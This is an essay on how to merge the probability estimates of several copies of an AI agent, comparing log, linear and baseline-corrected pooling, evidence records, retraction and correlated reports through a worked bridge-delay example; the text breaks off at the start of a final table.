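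Public evidence is common among copies, because two copies that receive the same text file learn exactly the same thing. A merge therefore has to be able to handle it. Dietrich notes that a strict Bayesian could say that information is almost never public among people, because two people watching a car arrive see it from slightly different angles and so learn slightly different things.

### Updating the baseline too

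Dietrich's impossibility result applies to rules whose only input is the members' current probabilities. The operator of a set of copies also has the baseline, and can update it on any evidence that every copy receives.

The announcement triples the bridge's baseline odds from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 0.429. The corrected product of the updated reports is then

3 × 4.5 × 1.5 / 0.75² = 36,

exactly what a single agent would have. In general, evidence with a ratio of L that reaches everyone adds n factors of L to the product and n − 1 factors to the divisor, which leaves one. Evidence that reaches one copy adds a single factor to the product and none to the divisor, which also leaves one. Both kinds of evidence count once, so the operator can merge on either schedule.

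If the operator forgets to update the baseline, the formula gives odds of 20.25 / 0.25² = 324, or a probability of 0.997. That result would be correct if the copies had found three separate items, each with a ratio of 3, because 12 × 27 = 324. The same three reports can therefore correctly merge to odds of 36 with the updated baseline or 324 with the old one. This doesn't contradict Dietrich's theorem, because the two histories give the rule different baselines.

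One practical way to keep the baseline current is to run an extra copy that does no research and reads only what every copy receives. Its probability is the baseline. The method also works if the copies adopt the merged belief after each round. Suppose all three copies and the baseline are at odds of 12 when the announcement appears. The announcement raises them all to 36, so the merged odds are 36³ / 36² = 36. If the baseline were left at 12, the result would again be 324.

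The tests so far have assumed that the announcement means the same thing to every copy. Genest's theorem also requires the members to share a likelihood for the new data. Copies usually will, because they interpret things alike, but what a copy has already read can change how much evidence an announcement gives it. Suppose the announcement about girders is replaced by a garbled press report of the engineer's memo. The report still has a likelihood ratio of 3 for B and C, who haven't seen the memo, but it gives no new evidence to A, who has. Because the pooled evidence already includes the memo, the pooled-evidence posterior should stay at odds of 12.

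Merging first and then multiplying by 3 would give 36, which counts the memo a second time. If each copy updates first, A stays at odds of 1, while B and C move to 4.5 and 1.5. With the updated baseline, the result is 1 × 4.5 × 1.5 / 0.75² = 12, which is correct. This works because the formula is Bayes' rule conditioned on the press report, and the three findings are still independent given the report. When an operator suspects that public news overlaps with a copy's finding, it is safer to let the copies read the news before merging.

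A single baseline fails when evidence reaches only some copies. If only A and B read the girder announcement, the correct odds are still 36. Using the original baseline counts the announcement twice and gives 3 × 4.5 × 0.5 / 0.25² = 108. Using the updated baseline leaves the announcement out and gives 6.75 / 0.75² = 12. To get 36, the operator has to know which copies read it.

### Evidence that rules possibilities out

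The log pool needs no correction for some kinds of evidence. Baccelli and Stewart consider agents who share a prior that gives every possibility some probability. Each agent learns a true event in the domain, updates on it, and announces a complete set of probabilities. Baccelli and Stewart prove that the log pool, with any positive weights that sum to one, then gives exactly what one agent would believe after learning all the events.

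Suppose a loaded die lands on six twice as often as on any other number, so the copies share a prior of 2/7 for six and 1/7 for each other number. Someone rolls it behind a screen. Copy A learns that the number is even, and copy B learns that it is greater than three.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Copy B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
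| Log pool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Linear pool | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

Between them, the copies know that the roll was a four or a six, and a six is twice as likely. The log pool gives the correct result. It assigns zero probability to any number that either copy has ruled out, and the remaining numbers keep their prior proportions because the weights sum to one. The linear pool still gives some probability to a two and a five, even though, for each number, one of the copies knows it didn't come up. The plain product rule would square the prior proportions and give a six a probability of 4/5 instead of 2/3.

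Overlapping evidence does no harm here. Suppose both copies also hear from the same person that the number isn't six. A now divides its belief equally between two and four, and B between four and five. The log pool assigns probability 1 to four, as would a single agent with all the evidence, because ruling out six twice has the same effect as ruling it out once. In the bridge example, by contrast, counting the engineer's memo twice raised the result from 0.75 to 0.923.

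The log pool can also go beyond every individual report, though not on a yes-or-no question. In the die example, both copies give a six 1/2, and the pool gives it 2/3. Baccelli and Stewart show that in their setting this happens, for some event, exactly when the group knows more than any one member. If the copies had reported only on "six" against "not six" instead of reporting all six probabilities, the log pool would have given a six 1/2, again because lumping hypotheses together loses information.

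Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, doubt that the result strongly supports the log pool. They show that a pool based on the harmonic mean gives the same answers, since a pool only has to keep zero probabilities at zero and preserve the prior proportions. They also object that the method needs so much information that it defeats its own purpose. Anyone who sees copy A's row of the table can tell that A learned the number was even, so it would have been easier for A to report that directly.

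Their coin example shows what happens when the evidence is outside the domain. Two people start with the same prior and watch separate sets of 100 flips, one with 70 heads and the other with 30. If they pool their probabilities for complete sequences of flips, each person's evidence is an event (these flips landed this way), and the log pool is exact. But 200 flips have about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, so it is much more practical to pool probabilities for the coin's bias. The flips don't rule out any bias, so the log pool goes back to averaging the evidence, as if the two people had seen 50 heads in 100 flips. Most of what an agent reads is similar, such as a memo that makes a late opening more likely without ruling anything out.

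### The case for the linear pool

Dietrich calls the linear pool's failure to update properly "a death penalty for the averaging rule", but Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that the order of averaging and updating sometimes ought to matter. In Yang's example, Alice assigns a probability of 0.9 to there being no disease outbreak and 0.1 to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Averaging their new opinions equally gives a mild outbreak a probability of 1/2, while averaging their original opinions equally and then updating gives it 1/11. Yang finds the lower figure reasonable, because Alice thought an outbreak unlikely and has lost some credibility.

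The same thing happens in the bridge example. With the earlier 90% and 30% figures, copies A, B and C would have given the girder announcement probabilities of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.50 before it came. Averaging the copies' beliefs and then updating gives the same result as updating each copy first and then taking an average weighted by these probabilities. The weighting gives B slightly more influence and C slightly less than an equal average would, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.723 and 0.733.

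Reweighting makes sense if one source may be better than another, but copies of one agent have the same abilities. C expected the announcement less than B did because C had found a photograph rather than a lawsuit, which is no reason to trust C less.

Yang also proves that a group that always commutes and meets two unanimity conditions must be a dictatorship. If it only has to commute when everyone agreed beforehand on the probability of the new event, it must use a linear pool. Both results need at least four possible states. The log pool can always commute without being a dictatorship because it breaks one of the unanimity conditions, which requires the group to respect any comparison of bets on which all its members agree. In the die example, both copies think a dollar bet on a six is worth 50 cents, but the log pool values it at 67 cents. Overruling a unanimous view may look like an abuse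 in a panel of advisers, but it is often the purpose of merging copies, because the group has evidence that no single copy has.

The better arguments for the linear pool depend on how the pooled opinion will be used. Stewart and Ojea Quintana list several things a pooled opinion can be, including a compromise for group decisions and "a rough summary" of the individual opinions. For a compromise, it may be good that members with equal weights have equal influence and that the result stays within the range of the members' views. An operator who wants to describe what the copies currently think can reasonably use an average.

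Averages also predict frequencies well. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that if two people have watched large samples of coin flips of equal size, the mean of their predictions for the next flip will be close to the prediction based on all the data. Suppose two copies start out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, then see 60 and 70 heads in 100 flips each. The first puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 0.598, and the second puts it at 0.696. The mean is 0.647, and the exact answer from all 200 flips is 0.649.

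The linear pool is exactly right in one case. Suppose the operator gives two copies the same evidence but tells one to assume that the contractor's lawsuit goes to trial and the other that it settles. They give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for a late opening. If a trial has a probability of 0.3, the probability of a late opening is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. This is the ordinary rule for averaging over cases, and Bayesian model averaging uses it with the probabilities of the models as weights. When the girder announcement arrives, the operator has to update the weights as well as the reports, because the announcement was more likely in the trial scenario. The trial's weight rises to 0.375, and the average becomes 0.830, the same as updating 0.62 directly. Leaving the weights at 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.814. So the inconsistency comes from fixed weights, and here the operator knows how to change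 them.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana prefer to represent the group's opinion as the whole set of weighted averages of its members' opinions, rather than as a single number. For the bridge, that set is every probability from 0.333 to 0.6. Updating each of these on the girder announcement gives the range from 0.6 to 0.818. Updating the copies first gives the same range, because the method is externally Bayesian. Like the linear pool but unlike the log pool, it also commutes with imaging, a way of supposing something true by moving the probability of each excluded possibility to the most similar remaining ones. The set preserves the disagreement between the copies but doesn't add up their evidence, so neither range contains the pooled-evidence posterior, which was 0.923 before the announcement and 0.973 after it.

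### Uncertain evidence and reports read in sequence

Sometimes evidence makes a claim more likely without establishing it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example is seeing a coat by candlelight. It looks blue, but you aren't sure. Jeffrey conditioning is a way of updating in such cases. If your probability for E becomes x, your new probability for any other claim H is

P(H | E) × x + P(H | not E) × (1 − x).

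Your beliefs about H given E, and given not-E, stay the same. Only the weights on the two cases change.

Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, proved that externally Bayesian rules also commute with Jeffrey conditioning if we describe the shared experience by how much it changes everyone's odds. Conversely, for discrete distributions, any rule that commutes with Jeffrey conditioning in this form must be externally Bayesian. If the shared experience instead sets everyone's probability for E to the same number, neither the log pool nor the linear pool commutes in general.

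This matters for how an operator words a message to the copies. Suppose it tells them all to treat a crane breakdown as 70% likely. For a copy that was at 10%, this is equivalent to evidence that multiplies its odds by 21, but for a copy that was at 60%, the multiplier is only 1.6. The second copy may have been at 60% because it had already heard about the crane, and the instruction discards that information. Telling every copy to triple its odds would let each keep what it had found.

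The same issue comes up when one agent reads several opinions in turn. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) imagine a reader who is 40% confident that a candidate will win and then sees a columnist put the chance at 80%. The reader combines the two numbers, then uses Jeffrey conditioning to adjust related beliefs. The reader then does the same with a second columnist's opinion about another race. The order in which the reader opens the columns shouldn't affect the reader's final beliefs.

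In their example, the reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that the second candidate will win, and thinks the first candidate's victory would make the second's more likely. The second columnist's probability is 0.6. If the reader uses upco, which multiplies the opinions, the final probability for the second candidate is 0.724 in either order. If the reader splits the difference each time, it is 0.592 when they read the first race's column first and 0.627 when they read it second. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among rules that meet four conditions, only upco guarantees the same result in either order. The rule must treat the two opinions symmetrically and respond continuously to changes in them. When one opinion is 0.5, raising the other must raise the result, and two opinions of 0.5 must combine to 0.5.

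Copies should not satisfy the last condition unless their baseline happens to be 0.5. With a baseline of 0.2, two copies that each report 0.5 have each found evidence that multiplies the odds by 4, so if they found different evidence, their reports should combine to 0.8. The theorem is therefore not an argument against correcting for the baseline, and with the correction, the order of the reports still doesn't matter. Pettigrew and Weisberg trace the reason to earlier results by Field and Wagner, which show that Jeffrey updates commute when each one multiplies the odds by the same factor regardless of when it comes. The factor for a copy's report is its reported odds divided by the baseline odds, whatever the reader believes at the time.

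A coordinating agent can therefore read the bridge reports as they arrive, even if some predate the girder announcement and some don't. It has to divide the odds in each report by the baseline at the time the copy wrote it. Suppose A reports odds of 1 before the announcement, and B and C report 4.5 and 1.5 after it. The factors are 1/0.25 = 4, 4.5/0.75 = 6 and 1.5/0.75 = 2. The coordinator starts from 0.25, multiplies by these three factors and 3 for the announcement, and gets 36 regardless of the order. If it divided B's odds by the old baseline, B's factor would be 18, and the announcement would count twice.

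## Merging when it is known which evidence is shared

In the overlapping history of the bridge, A and B read the same engineer's memo, and the evidence supports a probability of 0.75. The baseline-corrected product still gives 0.923, because it corrects for the repeated baseline but counts the memo twice. An operator who knows what evidence the copies share can divide out the overlap. Or the copies can list what they found, so the operator can count each item once.

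### Dividing out the overlap

For two copies, the rule is

merged odds = (odds of copy 1 × odds of copy 2) / odds on what they share.

The divisor is the belief of an agent that has seen only the evidence that both copies have seen. It includes the baseline, so if the copies share no findings, dividing by it gives the baseline-corrected product again.

For the bridge, the operator merges A and B first and then adds C.

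1. A and B share the baseline and the memo. An agent with only those would have odds of 0.25 × 4 = 1.
2. Merging A and B gives 1 × 1.5 / 1 = 1.5.
3. C shares only the baseline with that pair, so the final odds are 1.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 3, or a probability of 0.75.

In this example, A's report can serve as the divisor in step 2 because A read only the memo. Usually, to get the divisor, the operator would have to start an extra copy from the baseline and show it only the shared documents.

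Dietrich extends the rule to any number of people and any pattern of sharing, using the example of three jurors who have all read the charge. Juror 1 also hears the first witness report and notices that the defendant is nervous. Juror 2 hears the second witness report and notices a smile. Juror 3 hears both reports and talks to the defendant in private. Suppose each juror's odds of guilt are 0.5 after reading the charge, and the likelihood ratios are 4 for the first report, 3 for the second, 1.5 for the nervousness, 2 for the smile and 0.5 for the private talk. Each juror then has final odds of 3.

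The baseline-corrected product would give 3³ / 0.5² = 108, because it counts both witness reports twice. Jurors 1 and 2 share only the charge, so they merge to 3 × 3 / 0.5 = 18. That pair shares the charge and both reports with juror 3, and this shared evidence gives odds of 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6. The final odds are 18 × 3 / 6 = 9, a probability of 0.9.

The work this method requires grows quickly with the size of the group. A group of n people has 2ⁿ − 1 possible subgroups, or 1,023 for ten people, and every subgroup with information shared only among its members has to form a belief based on it. Dietrich thinks this is manageable if few subgroups have such information, as on a climate panel where the physicists, the biologists and the meteorologists each share only their own field's information.

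It is often easier to give the shared evidence to everyone. If the operator shows C the memo, C's odds rise to 2 and the baseline rises to 1. The memo is then public evidence, so the ordinary formula gives 1 × 1.5 × 2 / 1² = 3.

### Merging records instead of probabilities

An evidence record is a list of identified items, each with its likelihood ratio. In the overlapping history, the copies would return these records:

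- A: memo (4)
- B: memo (4), budget notice (1.5)
- C: photograph (2)

The operator takes the union of the records, which is the set of items that appear in at least one of them, and doesn't need to work out the overlap in advance. The union contains the memo, the budget notice and the photograph, so the odds are 0.25 × 4 × 1.5 × 2 = 3. In the separate history, the union would contain the memo, the lawsuit and the photograph, and the same procedure would give odds of 12.

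The union removes repeated items, but different items can still depend on one another, in which case one agent has to assess them together.

Murphy tested how well a language model can supply ratios for individual findings. For each batch of search results, the model rated how typical the text would look if the event was going to happen and if it wasn't, and Murphy turned the two ratings into a likelihood ratio. Multiplying the ratios overcounted related results, so Murphy raised each ratio to a power below 1. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7 on a 100-point accuracy scale, compared with 70.4 for an agent that revised its probability as it read and 63.1 for the starting probabilities alone. When the model rated each batch without any information about earlier ones, the best power was 0.05, which ignores nearly all the evidence. Murphy chose the powers on the same questions used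 for scoring, so these results probably overstate the method's accuracy. For now, it seems wise to keep the text of each item, or a good summary, in the record so that an agent can read the whole union before giving a probability.

### What counts as the same item

The union works only if copies use the same identifier for the same evidence. If A files the memo under one name and B under another, the memo counts twice. Software can guard against this by assigning the identifiers. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a shared memory in which software assigns each entry an identifier and a content hash, a short code calculated from the exact content, and agents can't supply their own. But a hash only detects exact matches, so it would not reveal that two differently worded newspaper articles came from the same press release.

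One of the forecasting prompts in *AlphaBet* distinguishes the identifier of a search or page visit from that of an article, and warns that two articles may contain the same underlying report. In a worked example, the agent finds a republished version of a report it has already used and leaves its probability unchanged. Evidence should be counted once per evidence root, which is the original observation or document from which the other reports descend.

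Copies may also read different parts of one source. Suppose A reads the opening chapter of an inspection report, B reads an appendix, and each finds a separate warning of delay. Counting the report as a single item would discard one of the warnings, but the warnings are not independent, because both depend on the inspector's reliability.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the inspector is reliable. If the inspector is reliable, each warning has a 60% chance of appearing if the bridge will open late and a 10% chance if it won't. If the inspector is unreliable, each warning has a 30% chance either way. One warning then has a likelihood ratio of 3.9. Multiplying two such ratios gives 14.9, but the correct ratio for both warnings together is 11.8, because both are worthless if the inspector is unreliable. The record should therefore identify both the root and the passage. The operator can take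 the union of the passages and have one agent judge all the passages from each root together.

### Three tests for a merge

Set union has three useful properties, which *Verifying Strong Eventual Consistency in δ-CRDTs* (2020) defines for merges in general:

- **Duplicates:** merging in the same record again changes nothing (the merge is idempotent).
- **Order:** A merged with B equals B merged with A (it is commutative).
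- **Grouping:** merging A and B and then adding C gives the same result as merging A with the combination of B and C (it is associative).

Union passes all three because an item belongs to the result if at least one record contains it, regardless of how many records contain it or when they arrived.

Distributed computing relies on the same properties. A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, is a data structure that several machines can each hold and edit without contacting the others. Messages may arrive late, out of order or twice, yet machines that have received the same updates end up with the same data. The simplest example in *ConflictSync* (2025) is a set that can only grow, which machines merge by taking the union of their copies.

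*Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2023) distinguishes designs that send operations from designs that send the whole state. An operation such as "add one to the counter" gives the wrong count if it arrives twice, so the network has to deliver it exactly once. A likelihood ratio sent on its own has the same problem, because a second delivery of "multiply the odds by 4" counts the memo again, although the order of delivery doesn't matter. A record is more like a state, which a copy can safely send repeatedly.

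An operator can run these tests on any merging rule. The table uses the separate history and merges two inputs at a time with equal weights.

| Rule | A and B | Then B again | (A and B), then C | A, then (B and C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.442 | 0.483 |
| Log pool | 0.551 | 0.575 | 0.439 | 0.482 |
| Product rule | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| Baseline-corrected product | 0.857 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
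| Union of records | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.923 | 0.923 |

Every rule here passes the order test, but only the union stays the same when B's report is repeated. An average could pass the grouping test if it were stored with a count of the reports it includes, but a repeated report would still change it.

A rule can pass all three tests and still be wrong. For example, keeping only the highest probability passes them but gives 0.6 for the bridge. A merge also has to add up evidence that is separate. *A Principled Analysis of Merging Operations in Possibilistic Logic* (2013) distinguishes dependent sources, for which ignoring repetition is appropriate, from independent sources, whose repetition is confirmation. Records can handle both cases, because memos from two engineers who inspected the bridge separately have different roots even if they reach the same conclusion. A useful fourth test is therefore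 to compare the merged result with the pooled-evidence posterior on a small case where the operator can calculate it.

Two copies may read the same memo and disagree about its strength, one giving it a ratio of 4 and the other 5. The union should keep both readings, each with its own identifier, and the calculation should then count the memo once, using the geometric mean of the two readings, about 4.5. Averaging during the merge would make the result depend on how the merges were grouped. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) describes an agent memory that merges by plain union and chooses between conflicting entries afterwards, without changing the stored history.

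The order test is especially important when a language model takes part. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), which proposes using language models to analyse software, warns that the order in which a model handles its tasks can affect the result, because its answers may depend on what is in its context at the time.

### Merging, copying and merging again

Long tasks may take several rounds, with new copies starting from each merged belief. All the new copies share that belief, so it becomes the new baseline.

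Suppose the first round ended at odds of 3. The operator makes three new copies, and each finds a separate item with a ratio of 2 and reports odds of 6. The correct merge is 6³ / 3² = 24, which is the same as 3 × 2 × 2 × 2. If the operator instead divides by the original prior odds of 0.25, the result is 6³ / 0.25² = 3,456, which gives a probability of 0.9997 instead of 0.96. This counts the first round's evidence, which had a combined ratio of 12, three times instead of once, so the odds are 12² = 144 times too high.

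The error occurs even without new evidence. If the three copies had found nothing, each would have reported odds of 3, and the old divisor would have given merged odds of 432. The agent would have gone from 0.75 to 0.998 just by copying itself and merging. The error also compounds over repeated merges. If another three copies each found an item with a ratio of 2, the correct odds would be 192, but an operator who kept using the original prior would get about 5 trillion. A good check is to merge copies that have done nothing, which should leave the belief unchanged.

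If a copy misses a merge, its next report should be divided by the odds it last reported. Suppose C reported odds of 0.5 in the first round, kept working without adopting the merged belief, and now reports 1.5. The merge already includes everything behind the 0.5, so C's new evidence has a ratio of 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. Dividing by the original 0.25 would count the photograph again, and dividing by the merged odds of 3 would give a ratio below 1, turning evidence for a late opening into evidence against it.

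This bookkeeping is unnecessary with records. The new copies return the old items along with their own, and taking the union removes the repeats, leaving the three original items and three new ones. The odds are then 0.25 × 12 × 8 = 24. To keep the record short, the operator could replace the first round's items with one entry for their combined ratio, but could then no longer remove just one of them.

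### What each copy needs to send

| What a copy sends | Size | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Final probability | One number | Merge separate evidence, if the operator already knows the baseline |
| Probability and baseline | Two numbers | Merge separate evidence, even from copies that started at different points |
| Likelihood ratio | One number | The same, and apply the evidence to a different prior |
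| Itemised record | A few lines per item | Merge overlapping evidence and withdraw single items |
| Raw evidence | Everything the copy read | All of the above, and have another agent reassess every item |

The first three options can handle overlap only if the operator also has a belief, or a likelihood ratio, for the shared evidence. They let the operator remove a copy's whole contribution later, but not the contribution of a single document. Koliander and colleagues note that fusing final distributions is popular because it works however each agent reached its answer, needs little communication and can keep the raw data private. Calculating the full posterior generally requires more information, including the agents' likelihoods and priors and any dependence between them.

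In Murphy's experiment, the text from one search step averaged 7,571 characters, while a summary written for the question averaged 798. At those sizes, sending summaries instead of the raw text would cut the volume by almost 90%. But a summary written for one question may omit what matters for another, so an operator who expects the questions to change should store the raw text and put a pointer to it in the record.

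### Withdrawing evidence that turns out to be false

Suppose the merged odds are 3 when the operator learns that someone forged the engineer's memo. With a record, the operator can drop the memo and recalculate the odds as 0.25 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.75, or a probability of 0.43. With only the final probabilities, the operator can't tell how much of B's 0.6 came from the memo.

Dropping the memo changes its ratio to 1, not 1/4, which would mean believing the opposite of what the memo said. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) cites a classic theory of belief change in which the term for this kind of removal is contraction. If the forgery is itself informative, perhaps because the forger wanted to frighten investors, it enters the record as a new item with its own ratio.

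Dividing out an item's stored ratio can give the wrong answer when items depend on one another. In the earlier website example, a clean update log favoured a failed disk by a factor of 1.98, and a clean power log then favoured it by a factor of about 50. If the update log turns out to be from the wrong day, dividing out only its 1.98 leaves a probability of 0.96 that the disk failed. The power log alone supports a probability of only 0.498, so the operator needs to reassess the remaining items from the start.

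Withdrawal also conflicts with union. If the operator deletes the memo from the merged record but B still has it, the next union brings it back. Volkov and colleagues solve this by adding each retraction as a new entry instead of deleting anything. The union keeps both the item and its retraction, and later calculations skip any item that has a retraction. This works even if the retraction arrives before the item does.

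In Volkov and colleagues' system, a retraction can specify either the exact entry or the content of the claim. They tested both methods on 13 constructed correction tasks. Retracting by content worked on all 13, while retracting by exact identifier worked on ten, because in some tasks the faulty entry's identifier was unavailable. But a retraction by content also blocks later entries that make the same claim. A genuine memo that later reports the same delay as the forged one should still count, so retractions of evidence should specify the root.

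Other replicated sets keep an item if one copy adds it while another is removing it. In the observed-remove set, described in *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, a removal cancels only the additions that the removing copy has already seen. This would be wrong for a forged memo, but it makes sense for withdrawing one copy's misreading of a real memo, since another copy's separate reading should stand.

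Agents store conclusions as well as evidence, and a conclusion can remain stored after its source is retracted. Since the 1970s, programs called truth maintenance systems have recorded the reasons for each belief and withdrawn the belief when its reasons fail. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) applies the idea to networks of facts built by language models. Each conclusion has one or more bundles of evidence, each marked by the model as sufficient by itself. When a source is retracted, the conclusion stays if at least one bundle is intact. In one real case, a retraction left an inferred link and a summary with no support. Neither mentioned the retracted paper, so searches kept returning them.

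It is hard to know what a model relied on to reach a conclusion. The bundles in *Keep Your Receipts* are the model's own account, so the paper audits them by deleting the cited evidence and checking whether the model still reaches the conclusion from what remains. *MemShift* (2026) reports that a log of everything the model read only approximates what a conclusion depends on. New evidence can also undermine an old item without mentioning it. *TRACE* (2026) uses one model step to propose such cases and another to check them against the original observations, and acknowledges that it may miss some.

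### Agents that keep records outside the model

Several recent agents keep a record outside the model's context (the text available to the model when it answers). *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks scientific claims against the literature. It stores facts in a separate file, linking each to its source paper and marking whether it supports or refutes the claim. Ai and colleagues compared it on 718 claims with an agent that had the same model and search tools but kept everything in its context. The agent with the file agreed with expert databases more often in four of the five sets of claims. The largest gap was in nuclear physics, at 52% against 18%, mostly because the other agent declined to answer 71% of the time. The paper also names Kosmos, a scientific agent from 2025, as keeping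 such a record.

Keeping a record doesn't guarantee better answers. One version of the *AlphaBet* agent kept a notebook across forecast dates, with a ledger of facts marked as active or superseded. It did slightly worse than a version that started afresh on each date. The researchers suggest this happened because training never rewarded the agent for writing notes that helped later forecasts.

These records are also only partly suited to merging beliefs. The *AlphaBet* ledger lists which outcomes a fact supports or rules out, and Ai and colleagues' file marks each fact's stance, but neither includes a likelihood ratio. An operator could take the union of two such records and count each fact once, but an agent would still have to judge how strong each fact is as evidence. Links to sources are often incomplete too. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in agents,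 found that systems often record sources or tool calls, but few connect these with the support for each claim and the history of each memory. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tests the whole chain.

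## Estimating how much each extra copy adds

If two copies read the engineer's memo and give it likelihood ratios of 4 and 5, using a ratio of about 4.5 counts the memo once and treats the copies as one reader of average skill. That can be too cautious, because one copy may misread a table or make an arithmetic error, and the other copy's reading can make up for it. But because a mistake by the engineer affects both readings, they can't be worth as much as readings of two unrelated memos.

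In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) works out how much an extra report adds in such cases and checks the answer with more than 20,000 calls to a language model.

### When a report adds nothing

Let Θ stand for whatever the operator wants to know, R for the reports already merged and Z for a new one. On Bara's definition, Z adds nothing if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already has R. It is zero exactly when adding Z to R would not change the correct probabilities for Θ, whatever Z contains. Bara calls a report that adds nothing in this way an epistemic Sybil, after the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one participant pretends to be many.

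Under this definition, how much a report adds depends on what the operator already has, not on how the report is worded. A copy can translate the memo, criticise it or argue from it at length and still add nothing for an operator who has read it properly, though someone who hasn't seen the memo could learn a lot from a summary. A report can also be useless alone but useful alongside others. The fact that the engineer worked from last year's calendar is irrelevant to the bridge unless the operator also has the engineer's memo.

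If every report derives from a source E and nothing else, the reports together can't contain more information about Θ than E does:

I(Θ; Y₁, …, Yₘ) ≤ I(Θ; E).

Bara calls this the no-minting principle, and it follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result. Later reports can still be useful to the operator, since the first copy may have extracted only part of what the source contains.

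### Identical reports with different origins

Bara proves that no rule can reliably determine from the reports alone whether one is a copy of another. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a prior of 0.5, and a report that is right 70% of the time comes back yes, raising the probability of yes to 0.700. If a second yes is just a copy of the first, the probability should stay at 0.700. If it comes from separate evidence and is also right 70% of the time, the odds become (7/3)² = 49/9, and the probability rises to 0.845.

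The operator sees the same two yeses in both cases, so any fixed answer is wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them, half the gap between the two correct answers. Picking the answer at random doesn't reduce the expected error. The gap widens with more reports. Ten yeses support a probability of 0.700 if nine are copies of the first, and 0.9998 if all ten are separate.

The bridge's two histories had the same problem, but here the operator even knows how accurate each report is. The proof only rules out a method that works in every case, so similar wording can still be a useful clue to a common origin.

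Records of where each report came from help an operator estimate how much each extra copy adds, but the operator also needs a model of how the reports depend on each other. The records can show that two copies read the same memo, but not how strongly their readings depend on each other. Reports from separate sources can also be dependent, since the same bad weather may affect two sensors that share no data.

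### Several readings of one source

Suppose the question is how many days late the bridge will open. An engineer's schedule contains an estimate E, which differs from the true delay Θ by a random error with variance σ². Copy i reads the schedule and reports Rᵢ, which differs from E by a reading error with variance ν². All the errors are normally distributed and, for now, independent.

Averaging m reports does nothing about the engineer's error, because every report includes it, but it cuts the variance of the reading error to ν²/m. The precision of the average (one divided by its variance) is therefore

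Jₘ = 1 / (σ² + ν²/m).

Taking the average loses no information, because the reports are interchangeable. As the number of readers grows, the second term shrinks and the precision rises towards a limit of 1/σ², which is what the operator would get from one perfect reading of the schedule.

A single report has variance v = σ² + ν². Let ρ = σ²/v be the share of that variance that comes from the source, which is also the correlation between two copies' errors. Replacing σ² with ρv and ν² with (1 − ρ)v gives

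Jₘ = (1/v) × m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)].

Since 1/v is the precision of one report, the rest of the expression is the **effective number of reports**, the number of independent reports that would be as informative as these m dependent ones. It equals m when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. When ρ is between 0 and 1, it stays below 1/ρ however many copies the operator runs.

For example, suppose the engineer's error has a standard deviation of 6 days and each copy's reading error has a standard deviation of 8 days, so that ρ = 36/100 = 0.36. Four copies reading the schedule then carry as much information as 4/2.08 = 1.92 independent reports, and adding copies can never raise that number above 2.78. If the baseline is a delay of 10 days with a standard deviation of 10, and the four reports average 18 days, the merged estimate is 15.3 days with a standard deviation of 5.8. Treating the reports as independent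 would give 16.4 days with a standard deviation of 4.5, which understates the uncertainty.

The formula is much older than language models. Survey statisticians use it when they interview several people from one household. Clemen and Winkler (1985) applied it to experts in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, restates the formula and cites studies in which economic forecasters' predictions correlated at 0.82 to 0.96. At the low end of that range, any number of forecasters provides at most as much information as about 1.2 independent ones.

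Broomell and Budescu trace the correlation between judges to the cues they see, the weight they give each cue and their random error. Copies that read the same material and weigh it the same way differ only in their random error, so the model gives their estimates a correlation of 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the ratio of error variance to signal variance in each estimate. If the error variance is a tenth of the signal variance, two copies' estimates correlate at 0.91.

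### When the copies misread alike

Copies have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so an ambiguous table heading that misleads one of them will probably mislead the rest. Bara writes γ for the correlation between two copies' reading errors. Averaging can't remove the common part, so the average of m reports has variance

σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m,

and the ceiling on precision drops from 1/σ² to 1/(σ² + γν²). The formula for the effective number still holds, with ρ now equal to (σ² + γν²)/(σ² + ν²). If γ is 0.5 in the schedule example, ρ rises from 0.36 to 0.68, and unlimited readings are worth 1.47 reports instead of 2.78.

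### Averaging, adding and the cases in between

The effective number also connects two of the merging rules. In the Gaussian model, merging m equally dependent reports amounts to averaging the logarithms of their likelihood ratios and multiplying by the effective number. In odds,

merged odds = baseline odds × (geometric mean of the likelihood ratios)^(effective number).

This is the log pool when the effective number is 1 and the baseline-corrected product when it is m. Averaging is therefore right when reports are perfectly redundant, and adding is right when they are fully separate. Most real cases fall in between. The bridge reports had likelihood ratios of 4, 6 and 2, with a geometric mean of 3.63, so the merged probability of a late opening depends heavily on how correlated the reports are.

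| Correlation between reports | Effective number | Merged probability |
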